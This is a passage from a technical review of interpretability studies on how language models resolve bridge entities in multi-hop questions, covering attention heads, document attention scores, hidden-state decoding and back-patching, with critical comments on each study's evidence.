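The addressing heads might work the same way. They could be writing the pope's identity at "Pastorum", or something that helps later tokens attend to the right mention. The ablation at the description fits both possibilities.

The one exception was the case closest to a multi-hop question. When He and colleagues added a fitting profession after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", the model recovered the name noticeably more often but still failed most of the time. A wrong profession didn't help, and "a human" barely helped. "The author of *Princeps Pastorum*" fits John XXIII far more closely than "a physicist" fits Einstein, so the description may be able to store more information. But it comes in the question, long after the name, and nobody has run this test on it. Decoding the hidden state at "Pastorum" is one way to find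 out more.

### Other models and other ways to choose heads

Liu and colleagues did the location tests and ablations only on Qwen3-4B. For three other models, they selected eight heads in the same way and reported how well the search system worked with them:

| Model | Layers with the selected heads | Supporting passages in the top five, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16–17 of 28 | 81.5% |
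| Qwen3-4B | 18–22 of 36 | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18–23 of 36 | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13–14 of 32 | 83.5% |

With scores from any of the four models, the system beats the 74.7% it reaches without them, and the heads are in the middle layers of all four. This makes it likely that such heads exist in other models of similar size, but it doesn't show that the heads' scores peak at the right words or that the models depend on them. All four models are also much smaller than the best current ones.

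The search results also suggest that addressing heads differ from the retrieval heads other researchers have identified, which respond to relevant passages or copy text into the answer. When Liu and colleagues replaced their eight heads with retrieval heads identified by two other methods, the improvement fell from 8.4 points to 2.4 and 1.2. On four-hop questions, the system did little or no better than without a model. The comparison somewhat favours the addressing heads, because only they were chosen for finding described entities, using passages from the same collection.

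In another variant, Qwen3-4B wrote out the name of the entity that the question describes, and the system used that name instead of the pointer scores. It then found 80.9% of the supporting passages. The pointer scores were slightly more useful than the written answer, presumably because they rank every candidate, while the answer names only one.

Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked the heads of an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, by their attention to the bridge. The best heads were few and mostly in the middle and later layers. The layer that worked best for search was the 24th of 36, just above Liu and colleagues' range. Within that layer, the same eight heads ranked highest on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Llama and Mistral embedding models showed a similar concentration.

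The prompt begins with an instruction to find evidence that leads to the next document. When Song and colleagues replaced it with one about punctuation and style, the share of supporting documents found on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 95.8% to 83.2%. With an instruction to look for the final answer, the share was 92.0%. The model therefore attends to the bridge partly because of the instruction to look for it. Song and colleagues describe attention as a useful signal for search, not as an explanation of how the model reasons.

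### Heatmaps from *HeadRank*

*HeadRank* shows token-by-token attention heatmaps for six multi-hop questions and interprets them as attention moving from one document to the next through a bridge. The tokens with the strongest attention are often informative, but on closer inspection the six cases don't seem to support that interpretation.

| Question | Unnamed bridge | Tokens highlighted in the supporting passages |
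|---|---|---|
| What occupation did David Yates and Pietro Germi share? | none | "Yates"; a full stop |
| Does "Ortonesque" refer to Joe Orton or Henry James? | none | "Orton", "playwright" |
| Where did the composer of the 1926 film *Camille* die? | William Axt | "film"; "scores", "Born" |
| Who was the mother of Marianus V of Arborea? | Brancaleone Doria | "husband" |
| When was Lady Godiva's birthplace abolished? | Mercia | "Countess", "Godiva" |
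| When was the performer of *Till dom ensamma* born? | Mauro Scocco | "Till", "ensamma", "by"; a full stop |

The first two questions name both people, so they have no hidden bridge, and attention to "Yates" or "Orton" could come from matching words. In the other four, the highlighted tokens are words from the question, words for a relation such as "husband", or punctuation, and none is part of the bridge's name. Attention to these tokens isn't evidence that attention is higher at the bridge entity, though it may be how a model finds the right passage. For example, "husband" is the word that connects Marianus's father with his mother.

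The heatmaps also cannot show a hop, because they average the attention over all the words of the question. This hides whether one word attends to the first document and another to the second. The intensities seem to be scaled separately for each passage, since in the Godiva example "Godiva" reaches the maximum of 100 in an irrelevant passage about a film, just as "Countess" does in a supporting one.

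*HeadRank* selected these six cases because its method ranked the supporting passages at or near the top while the competing methods mostly failed. They don't show what the attention looks like when the method fails, or how often an irrelevant passage produces an equally neat pattern. Six cases would be too few for a measurement even without this selection.

The method also uses 211 search queries to train the model so that a few selected heads give more attention to more relevant passages. In the 4-billion-parameter model, five of the eight best heads were the same before and after training, and in the 0.6-billion-parameter model only two were. The heatmaps therefore show what attention can do after training, which may differ from what Qwen3 does by default. But the training queries came from ordinary web search, not multi-hop benchmarks, so the training didn't teach the heads to look for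 bridges.

In the biographies of Germi and Scocco, the strongest token is the full stop at the end of a sentence about who the person was. One explanation is that the full stop stores a summary of the sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) starts from this hypothesis, because a left-to-right model would benefit from collecting information about the whole sentence in one place. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that removing articles, commas and other minor tokens made models worse at answering questions, even when they removed only tokens that looked irrelevant.

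The other explanation is that the full stop is an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can act as a local sink, and suggests identifying such tokens by a high attention weight and a short value vector. *HeadRank* reports only the attention weights, so its heatmaps don't show whether the full stop is acting as a summary or a sink.

A measure like the pointer score could show whether the full stop in Scocco's biography carries information or is a sink. If it carries information, it would supply a large share of the head's output, whereas a sink would supply almost nothing. Liu and colleagues did not check this, because their score counts only the tokens that mention an entity.

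## Attention from the answer position to the supporting documents

At the answer position, the model has read the question and every document, so signs of both hops could appear there. Liu and colleagues found only weak pointer scores for later bridges at the last word of the question. Most other studies of the end of the prompt score whole documents instead of entities. For the *Princeps Pastorum* question, such a study would measure how much attention the model gives to the passage on the letter and how much to the biography of John XXIII.

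### Scoring a whole document

Huang and colleagues divide the text into blocks, such as the instructions, the question and each document. For head *h* in layer *l*, the grouped attention from block *X* to block *Y* is

$$\mathrm{GA}_{l,h}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{y\in Y}a^{(l,h)}_{x,y}.$$

This adds up the attention that each token of *X* gives to all of *Y*, then averages over the tokens of *X*. The Information Contribution (IC) score of a document *d* is the average of this quantity over the layer's heads, *H*, and over the tokens of the model's answer, *A*:

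$$\mathrm{IC}_l(d)=\frac{1}{|A||H|}\sum_{h\in H}\sum_{t\in A}\mathrm{GA}_{l,h}(t,d).$$

Despite its name, the score uses only attention weights, not value vectors. It also averages across heads, which dilutes the signal from specialised ones. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 heads per layer, so if one head put half its attention on the biography and the others put none there, the biography's score would be 0.018.

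Read literally, the formula uses attention from the answer's own tokens, which come just after the positions that predict them. At "Vatican", the model has already produced the word, so attention to "Vatican City" in the biography might only reflect matching words. Attention from the colon before it would be better evidence of how the model found the answer. It is unclear from the formula which of these positions the recorded weights belong to.

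A document score also cannot isolate attention to the bridge entity, because the biography contains both John XXIII's name and the place where he died, and attention to either raises the score equally.

### Right and wrong answers

Huang and colleagues computed IC scores for three versions of Qwen2.5 7B on the 2,417 questions in the MuSiQue development set. The versions were the standard model answering directly, a model they fine-tuned on MuSiQue, and a model they fine-tuned with the causal mask removed within the prompt. In all three, the last-hop document received the most attention when the answer was right, and its lead over the other supporting documents was smaller when the answer was wrong. When the standard model answered wrongly, the highest-scoring distractor received almost as much attention as the supporting documents, although selecting the highest of 16 to 18 distractors inflates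 its score.

The simplest explanation is that the last-hop document contains the answer, and a model attends to a word's source while writing that word. Single-hop questions would presumably show the same difference.

The team then shuffled each question's documents 20 times and recorded the peak score, the highest that any one document received. The median peak was 2.22 for correct answers and 1.72 for incorrect ones. The formula can't give values above 1, so these numbers must be on another scale, perhaps percentages. If the scale is linear, the peak was about 1.3 times as high for correct answers.

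That comparison mixes different questions, and easy questions may have higher peaks. A better test compares the 20 orders of the same question. When Huang and colleagues kept the answer from the order with the highest peak, accuracy was 33.7%, compared with 28.6% for the original order. Accuracy was almost twice as high for the orders with the highest peaks as for those with the lowest. The pattern also held on 2WikiMultiHopQA with ten shuffles, where choosing the highest peak raised accuracy from an average of 42.1% to 49.3% on compositional questions and from 15.0% to 19.4% on inference questions.

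The peak is therefore a useful hint about which answer to trust, but position could explain much of the result. The orders with the highest peaks tended to put the last-hop document near the end of the prompt. Even among the distractors, the last document usually received the most attention. The standard model also answered better when the supporting documents came last. So a late position might raise both attention and accuracy without one causing the other. Shuffling only the distractors, with the supporting documents fixed in place, would help separate these explanations.

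Document position also makes the first-hop scores harder to interpret. When five distractors separated each supporting document from the next, the first-hop document received more attention than any other except the last-hop one, but when there were no distractors between them, attention fell steadily from the last hop back to the first. Huang and colleagues suggest that the last-hop document can absorb information from a nearby first-hop document, but that the model must attend directly to a distant one.

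The positions of the supporting documents suggest a simpler explanation. In a four-hop question with 20 documents, they are in places 2, 8, 14 and 20 with wide spacing, and in places 17 to 20 with close spacing. A model that attends more to the beginning and end of a prompt would produce both patterns regardless of what the documents contain.

### Removing the first-hop document

If attention to the last-hop document depends on the first hop, removing the first-hop document should reduce that attention. Huang and colleagues tested this and also measured the effect on accuracy. To check whether the model could supply the missing fact without the document, they gave it the first-hop question alone, with no documents. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the removal.

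| Set-up | 2 hops, fact unknown | 3 hops, unknown | 4 hops, unknown | 2 hops, fact known | 3 hops, known | 4 hops, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 26.0 → 20.8 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 29.7 → 28.8 | 33.6 → 33.3 | 30.8 → 29.0 | 22.8 → 22.8 |
| Written reasoning | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 | 40.2 → 30.0 | 30.8 → 39.7 | 20.7 → 23.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 | 57.5 → 52.2 | 40.7 → 41.6 | 54.3 → 54.3 |
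| Fine-tuned, no causal mask in the prompt | 70.9 → 37.7 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 64.9 → 61.7 | 62.1 → 52.2 | 39.7 → 38.3 | 75.0 → 78.3 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 53.8 → 39.1 | 41.3 → 39.7 | 40.1 → 40.1 | 51.1 → 46.8 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 39.3 → 42.9 |

The first four rows are versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Flan-T5 XL has a separate encoder, which processes the whole prompt without a causal mask.

In the two-hop columns, removing the first-hop document lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 27.7 points when the model failed the first-hop question and by only 5.3 when it answered that question correctly. This suggests that the model normally uses the document but can often recall the missing fact instead. It still answered 36.2% of the questions correctly with neither the document nor, apparently, the fact. It probably hadn't memorised many of the final answers, since the standard model got only 8.3% of MuSiQue questions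 right with no documents. More likely, it found the answers in the last-hop document without using the first-hop fact, although failing the first-hop question doesn't prove that the fact was entirely absent from the model.

When the document was missing, accuracy fell by nearly two-thirds with written reasoning but by only a fifth with direct answering. Many of the standard model's correct direct answers may therefore not have needed the first hop.

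For longer chains, accuracy changed little in most cases and sometimes rose. The test is weaker for these chains because the document for the second hop usually mentions the first bridge entity too. Some groups are also small. For example, Flan-T5's rise from 36.6% to 53.7% is consistent with an increase from 15 to 22 correct answers out of 41.

Attention to the last-hop document hardly changed when the first-hop document was removed. For three- and four-hop questions, the curves for all the remaining documents were nearly the same as before. The change was largest for two-hop questions, but Huang and colleagues still describe the effect on the last-hop document as small. They did not report attention separately for known and unknown facts, so the model may have recalled the bridge entity from memory in some cases.

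High attention to John XXIII's biography is thus poor evidence that the model first identified him as the author of *Princeps Pastorum*. The question asks where someone died and mentions a papal letter, which may be enough to find a pope's biography. Low attention to the passage on the letter is also poor evidence that the model skipped the first hop, because it could have used that passage earlier, when it processed "Pastorum". A better test would include the biographies of both John XXIII and Pius XII, and change only the author's name in the passage on the letter from one to the other. If attention then moved from John XXIII's biography to Pius XII's, that would show that it depends on the first hop.

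### Retrieval heads and the copying score

The IC score averages over all heads, but a few of them may retrieve most of the information. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy information from a long prompt into the answer. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to repeat it. One such sentence says the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

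A head gets credit for a token when two conditions hold: the model outputs a token from the hidden sentence, and the head's highest attention weight is on that same token in the sentence. The retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|},$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the set the head copied. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Averaged over about 600 tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

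Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every tested model's score on the needle test below 50, while ablating random heads had much less effect. The retrieval heads seem to come from pretraining, since their scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions but below 0.1 between model families.

This score doesn't detect a bridge entity that the model never writes. Suppose a model answers the *Princeps Pastorum* question with just "Vatican City". A head that copies "Vatican" from the biography gets credit, but a head that moves information about John XXIII to the question's description gets none, however important it is. Even at the answer position, a head that attends to "John" while the model outputs "Vatican" scores zero for that step.

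If the model instead writes "The author was John XXIII, who died in Vatican City", the bridge becomes part of the output, and the copying score can count a head that copies it. This may explain a result from Wu and colleagues, who tested Mistral 7B on tasks that included MuSiQue. Ablating retrieval heads hurt performance when the model wrote out its reasoning, but barely affected direct answers. They suggest that direct answers came mostly from memory. Alternatively, direct answers to multi-hop questions may rely on heads that the copying score does not count.

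*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still applies this definition in work on improving long-context models. The definition is a sensible way to find the source of copied text, but its scores shouldn't serve as evidence about silent bridges.

### Heads selected by the relevant documents

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, drop the copying requirement. They score a head by the total attention that the question's tokens give to the relevant documents, averaged over those tokens. For a question *q* with relevant documents $D^*$, this is

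$$\text{QRscore}_h(q)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d\in D^*}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in d}a^{(h)}_{i,j}.$$

It has the same form as grouped attention but starts from the question instead of the answer. Song and colleagues' Bridge Focus Score also has this form, but uses the bridging words instead of whole documents.

The new score picks out mostly different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 copying heads. The expected overlap by chance is one, given the model's 1,024 heads, so the two groups are related. Ablating the 32 query-focused heads almost completely destroyed performance on the needle test. Ablating the copying heads did much less damage, even though they were selected on that test.

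To compare ways of choosing heads, the team used attention to search for relevant passages in LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. The table gives the percentage of relevant passages found. Each method used 16 heads except one, which used all of them.

| Heads | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Copying score, needle test | 81.5 | 70.7 |
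| Query-focused score, needle test | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Query-focused score, LongMemEval questions | 85.6 | 83.2 |

For Qwen2.5, most of the improvement over copying heads came from the new score rather than from more realistic questions.

The 70 LongMemEval questions used for selection needed only one piece of evidence each, while the test questions needed several. The heads therefore also work on multi-hop questions, but this is weak evidence that they connect hops. The score adds up attention to all relevant documents, so a head can score well by matching each document to the question separately. Questions that need several pieces of evidence also may not have a bridge entity.

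In *MuDAF*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured attention from the last token of the prompt, which is the answer position. They labelled the supporting passages by hand for 200 HotpotQA questions, each with about 9,000 words of context, and summed each head's attention over each passage.

They computed two scores. The first, F1, counts a passage as selected if its attention exceeds a threshold, then combines the share of selected passages that are supporting with the share of supporting passages that are selected. The second is stricter, and a head scores only if its top-ranked passages are exactly the supporting ones. For a two-hop question, the two supporting passages must be the top two.

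Unlike the copying score and the query-focused score, this strict score requires a trace of both documents at the same position, but it still doesn't require a bridge entity. HotpotQA includes comparison questions, such as one in the labelled set about whether *Miller v. California* or *Gates v. Collier* came to court first. A head could rank both passages highly for that question by matching the case names.

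In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads' F1 scores declined gradually, with no clear boundary between retrieval heads and the rest. Liu, Wu and their team treated the top 50 as retrieval heads. Ablating heads from this group severely reduced average performance on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, while ablating needle-test heads or random heads had a smaller effect. Heads that attend to supporting passages therefore seem to matter more on multi-hop benchmarks than heads that copy.

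They also trained the model to increase this attention. The training made the last token's query vector more similar to the average key vector of a supporting passage, and less similar to those of distractors, in eight selected heads. F1 scores for the answers improved on all three benchmarks:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 50.5 | 28.9 |
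| With eight weak heads trained to attend | 62.5 | 53.8 | 43.1 |
| With eight strong heads trained to attend | 69.6 | 66.2 | 48.2 |

The weak heads had retrieval scores near zero before training, yet training them produced much of the benefit on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The improvement therefore doesn't show what the strong heads did in the original model. The training also updated the whole model, not just the eight heads. Each example paired the question with only one supporting passage, so the added objective didn't train the model to go from one document to the next.

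### Heads that change from token to token

All these methods average over many questions to produce a fixed list of heads. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked which heads were active at each step as a model wrote its output. They first used a needle test with random strings, so the model could not know the answer from training.

In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about 13 heads copied the current token at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. Only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps were active at both.

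For HotpotQA, where the model has to do more than copy, Lin and their team used a broader score:

$$S(h,t)=\frac{\text{attention to the supporting facts}}{\text{attention to the context, without sinks and nearby tokens}}.$$

Here *t* is the step. The active heads again changed from step to step. Ablating the heads that scored highest at each step lowered performance far more than ablating the same number of fixed retrieval heads or random heads. The comparison favours the changing set, which by definition consists of the heads attending to the evidence at that step, but it still shows that a fixed list misses heads that performance depends on.

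A practical test gave a less clear result. A small network predicted the five most useful heads at each step from the model's hidden state, and the model could then see only the text around the tokens those heads attended to most. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the right answer 45.6% of the time with the predicted heads and 39.8% with five fixed heads. For Llama 3.2 3B, the fixed heads did better, with 42.8% against 38.4%. For the other three models, the difference was under two percentage points.

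These changes matter for bridge signals because the two hops may involve different heads at different moments. When a model writes out its reasoning, some heads might attend to the passage on the letter as it writes "John XXIII", and others to the biography as it writes "Vatican City". An average over the whole output would hide this difference. The HotpotQA score pools the supporting facts from both documents, so detecting the sequence would require separate scores for the first-hop and last-hop documents at each step.

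### Finding the next step and failing to take it

An artificial task makes the intermediate step easier to isolate. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a long list of links between nodes and asked it to write the path from one node to another. Each node on the path has only one outgoing link, so the model only has to find the right link at each step. They examined the second of four steps, where the relevant link depends on the node the model has just written.

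As the prompt grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% by attention, but the share of attention it received fell sharply, in parallel with accuracy.

The link to the next hop kept a high rank in these heads even as its share of their attention fell, so the two measures would suggest different conclusions about whether the heads still found it. A high rank also doesn't mean the correct link came first, because the top 5% of a very long list can include many wrong links.

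To test whether weak attention to the relevant tokens contributes to the errors, Ye and colleagues used these heads to find those tokens at each step, then raised the attention that every head in the model gave them. Accuracy on the path task rose from 19% to 33% at 16,000 tokens, but only from 1% to 2% at 32,000. On HotpotQA with 128,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46% to 52%. Weak attention therefore seems to cause some of the failures, but clearly not all.

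### One head that locates the answer

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) tried to use a single attention head to identify the source of an answer. They started with 1,000 questions about single facts and altered the accompanying text. For example, they changed the Space Needle's location from Seattle to New York, so a model that answers "New York" must be using the text.

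They then replaced the output of individual heads at the last position of the prompt with the output from a run on unrelated text, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Among the heads with the largest effect, they chose one that concentrated its attention on very few tokens. This head attended mainly to the answer in the text. For each answer token, their method, AttnAttrib, takes the passage of text that receives the head's highest attention. It then returns the top-scoring passages as the evidence.

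The method worked fairly well on HotpotQA, although the single-fact questions used to find the head had no bridge. The F1 scores compare the returned evidence with the annotated evidence:

| Number of hops, as labelled by Basu and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The hop labels probably reflect the number of supporting sentences. They can't count hops between documents, since every HotpotQA question has two supporting documents. Some of the groups with more than two hops are small, so the differences between them may not mean much.

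A score near 0.5 also doesn't require finding the first hop. If two sentences are needed and a method returns only the one with the answer, its F1 is 0.67, and if three are needed, it is 0.50. When four or five are needed, a score near 0.5 is harder to reach this way, but the additional sentences could come from the same document as the answer. To show that the head finds the first-hop document, the evaluation would have to score that document separately. Basu and colleagues recommend selecting heads on multi-hop questions for this purpose. They also looked for earlier components that feed into the important heads, where a first hop might appear, but found none that helped locate evidence in their single-fact data.

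For their most important result on interpreting attention, they replaced the answer in the text with a dash, so that a passage about the Antarctic mountain Vinson Massif described it as "Located in —". The model answered these questions from memory, but the head still attended strongly to the dash.

Strong attention to the right place therefore doesn't establish that the answer came from there. In the *Princeps Pastorum* example, such a head could attend to the sentence about John XXIII's death while the model recalled "Vatican City" from its training. When Basu and colleagues increased attention to the altered token in three important layers, the model followed the text in 92% of these cases. The head was already attending to the right place, but its normal level of attention was not enough to determine the answer.

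## Reading the bridge entity out of hidden states

Attention scores show where a head draws its information, but not what the hidden state holds afterwards, so researchers decode hidden states into words. Most have done so with questions the model answers from memory, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The name of the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, isn't in this prompt, so a trace of him in the hidden state at the end of "Superstition" cannot have been copied from the prompt.

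### Vocabulary projection and the entity recall score

Yang and colleagues built their entity recall score on vocabulary projection, which treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. For a bridge entity *e* at layer *l*, the score is

$$\text{EntRec}^{\,l}(e)=\log\,\text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(x^{l})\,W_U\right)_{e^{(0)}}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the hidden state at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", LayerNorm is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output matrix $W_U$, and $e^{(0)}$ is the first token of the bridge's name. The score is −4.6 if the projection gives "Stevie" a probability of 0.01, and −6.9 if it gives 0.001. A score means little on its own, so it is useful mainly for comparing prompts.

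The score uses only the first token of the entity's name, so it can't be used to distinguish Stevie Wonder from Stevie Nicks. "John" would be even more ambiguous, since it begins the names of John XXIII, John Paul II and John Lennon. The score also relies on every layer storing information in the same format as the last layer. Early layers often don't, so a low score there is weak evidence that the bridge entity is absent.

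The entity recall score is also hard to interpret because the output matrix is trained to predict the next token. At the last layer, the score is the log probability that "Stevie" comes next. A singer's name often appears soon after a description of the singer, so a high score may come from predicting the name as upcoming text rather than from preparing for the second hop.

### Trained probes and Patchscopes

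A trained probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. To build one for singers, a researcher would collect hidden states from the ends of many song descriptions, label each with the right singer, and fit the classifier. A probe can find information in whatever format a layer uses, but it can only choose among the singers in its training labels. It may also learn facts that the model never computed. If "Superstition" appears in the training examples, the probe itself can learn to link the title with Stevie Wonder. Testing the probe on songs it has not seen reduces this risk.

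Patchscopes uses the language model itself as the decoder. Biran and colleagues applied it to two-hop questions, and on the "Superstition" prompt their procedure would work like this:

1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at the end of "Superstition" from one layer.
2. Run a second prompt, which lists some names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with the placeholder "x".
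3. Replace the hidden state of "x" at a chosen layer with the saved one, and let the model continue the text.

If the continuation is about Stevie Wonder, the method has decoded the bridge. The model writes out a full name, which avoids the confusion with Stevie Nicks. The method also works on early layers, where Biran and colleagues could often decode a bridge that was not among the top tokens of a vocabulary projection.

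But the second run does further computation. If the saved state contains only the song title and the researcher inserts it at an early layer, the remaining layers may retrieve the singer's name. A hit therefore shows that the model can derive "Stevie Wonder" from the hidden state, but not that it had already done so in the original run.

The search also uses a lenient criterion for success. Biran and colleagues inserted each saved state at every layer, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them named the bridge. In a model with 32 layers, each saved state gets 96 chances. A useful baseline would be how often the same search names some other singer.

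### The two hops on TwoHopFact

Yang and colleagues tested the first hop by comparing Stevie Wonder's recall score for a prompt containing "the singer of 'Superstition'" with his score for an altered prompt. They changed either the song, for instance to "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, for instance to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model resolves descriptions, the score should be higher with the original wording. Changing the relation is the stricter test because the song title stays in the prompt, so an association between "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder cannot explain the difference.

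For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest. They then checked whether the model's output moved towards its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Writing $p_2$ and $p_1$ for the two output distributions and *H* for cross-entropy, which is lower when distributions are more alike, they measured similarity as

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2,p_1)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1,p_2).$$

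The table gives the share of prompts with the expected effect, at the best layer of each LLaMA 2 model. Chance is 50%.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song or other starting entity changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models recall the bridge more reliably, but they don't show the same improvement in using it. The 7B model's 71% warrants some caution because it comes from the last layer, where the score is just a next-token prediction. Its 63% for changed relations comes from a middle layer, so it doesn't have this problem.

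The second-hop test records only the direction of the change in the output, so a tiny change counts as much as one that determines the answer. The 64% is therefore not the share of questions in which the bridge determined what the model wrote.

The two effects occurred together in at most 46% of prompts in the 7B model. Two unrelated effects that occurred in 71% and 64% of prompts would coincide in about 45%. The combined figure therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence from the separate tests, even though it is well above the 25% expected from two coin flips.

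The results also varied widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. When prompts asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the 70B model showed the first-hop effect in every case when the anthem was changed, and the second-hop effect in 82% of cases. For other kinds of question there was little or no sign of either hop.

### Where and when the bridge appears

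Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could decode each entity. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. These are their results for four of the six models, on questions that the model answered correctly:

| Model | Bridge at the end of its description | Bridge at the last token | Answer at the last token |
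|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B (40 layers) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32 layers) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B (36 layers) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

The percentages are the share of questions in which the entity was decodable, and the layers are averages over those questions. In every model, the bridge appears at its description well before the answer appears at the last token. We would expect this if the model first identifies John Lennon and then looks up his wife.

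At the last token alone, the answer appears slightly earlier on average than the bridge does in the three LLaMA models in the table. A claim about which entity comes first therefore depends on the positions being compared. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't show that the order is reversed within any one question.

The timing only partly supports Biran and colleagues' view that models fail because they identify the bridge too late. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later for wrong answers than for right ones. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

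### Attention knockout and back-patching

Biran and colleagues used attention knockout to test whether information travels from the description to the last token. In seven consecutive layers, they set the last token's attention scores for the end of the description to minus infinity, which prevented the last token from attending to that position. If the answer changed, they concluded that important information normally passes between the two positions in those layers.

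They also looked for the bridge's name at the prompt's last token in two other ways, using Patchscopes and vocabulary projections of what each layer adds. At least one of the three checks gave a positive result in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. However, the blocked position is the last token of "Imagine", which carries the song title as well as any information the model has computed about its performer, so knockout alone doesn't show which of the two the prompt's last token depended on.

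Back-patching tests more directly whether the bridge arrives too late. Biran and colleagues saved a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. This runs some of the layers a second time, starting from the result of the first pass. If the fact about who John Lennon's wife is can be retrieved only in layers that the model passed before it identified Lennon, the second pass should help.

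At least one back-patch produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong. The highest figure came from patching Pythia 6.9B at the description. In the LLaMA models, patching the last token worked slightly better than patching the description, which suggests that the second hop fails more often than the first.

These figures use the best result over all pairs of layers, chosen by checking against the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some of the repairs may be luck. Biran and colleagues say back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work. It shows that many failures can be repaired without new knowledge, but a method that picked the layers beforehand would be much more convincing evidence about the mechanism.

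### A strong bridge and a wrong answer

Identifying the bridge can even interfere with answering the question. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied prompts in a different word order, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The bridge is his mother, Maria, and the answer is Leopold. At "mother", the model has enough information to identify Maria but has not yet read "spouse", so the hidden states there are the same as if the question were who Mozart's mother was.

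They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions in which all three entities were people, and compared three candidate answers. The model preferred the correct answer in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it preferred the answer reached by skipping the first relation, such as Constanze, Mozart's own wife.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues developed a method called logit flow. It breaks each layer's output into the contributions of individual neurons, and scores a contribution *v* to the output *s* by

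$$\text{Imp}(v)=\log p(s\mid h+v)-\log p(s\mid h),$$

where *h* is the hidden state entering the layer and the probabilities come from vocabulary projections. A second step traces which earlier neurons activated the important ones.

When the model wrongly favoured the bridge, the contribution from the position of "mother" was stronger than when it answered correctly. Yu and colleagues attribute this to timing. The late layers at "mother" hold Maria's name in a form ready for output. When the last token draws on them around layer 28 of 32, they push the answer somewhat towards Leopold but much more towards Maria, the bridge.

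Their remedy, back attention, lets an early layer attend to hidden states from later layers in a second pass, and learns during fine-tuning which ones to use. Adding it at layer 6 raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions from 11.5% to 47.8%, and three other models had similar gains. In the Mozart example, back attention at the last token learned to draw on layers 27 to 30 at "mother", as the explanation predicts. But the baseline models seem not to have been fine-tuned on the task, so part of the gain could come from the training rather than from back attention.

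### Whether the bridge comes before the answer

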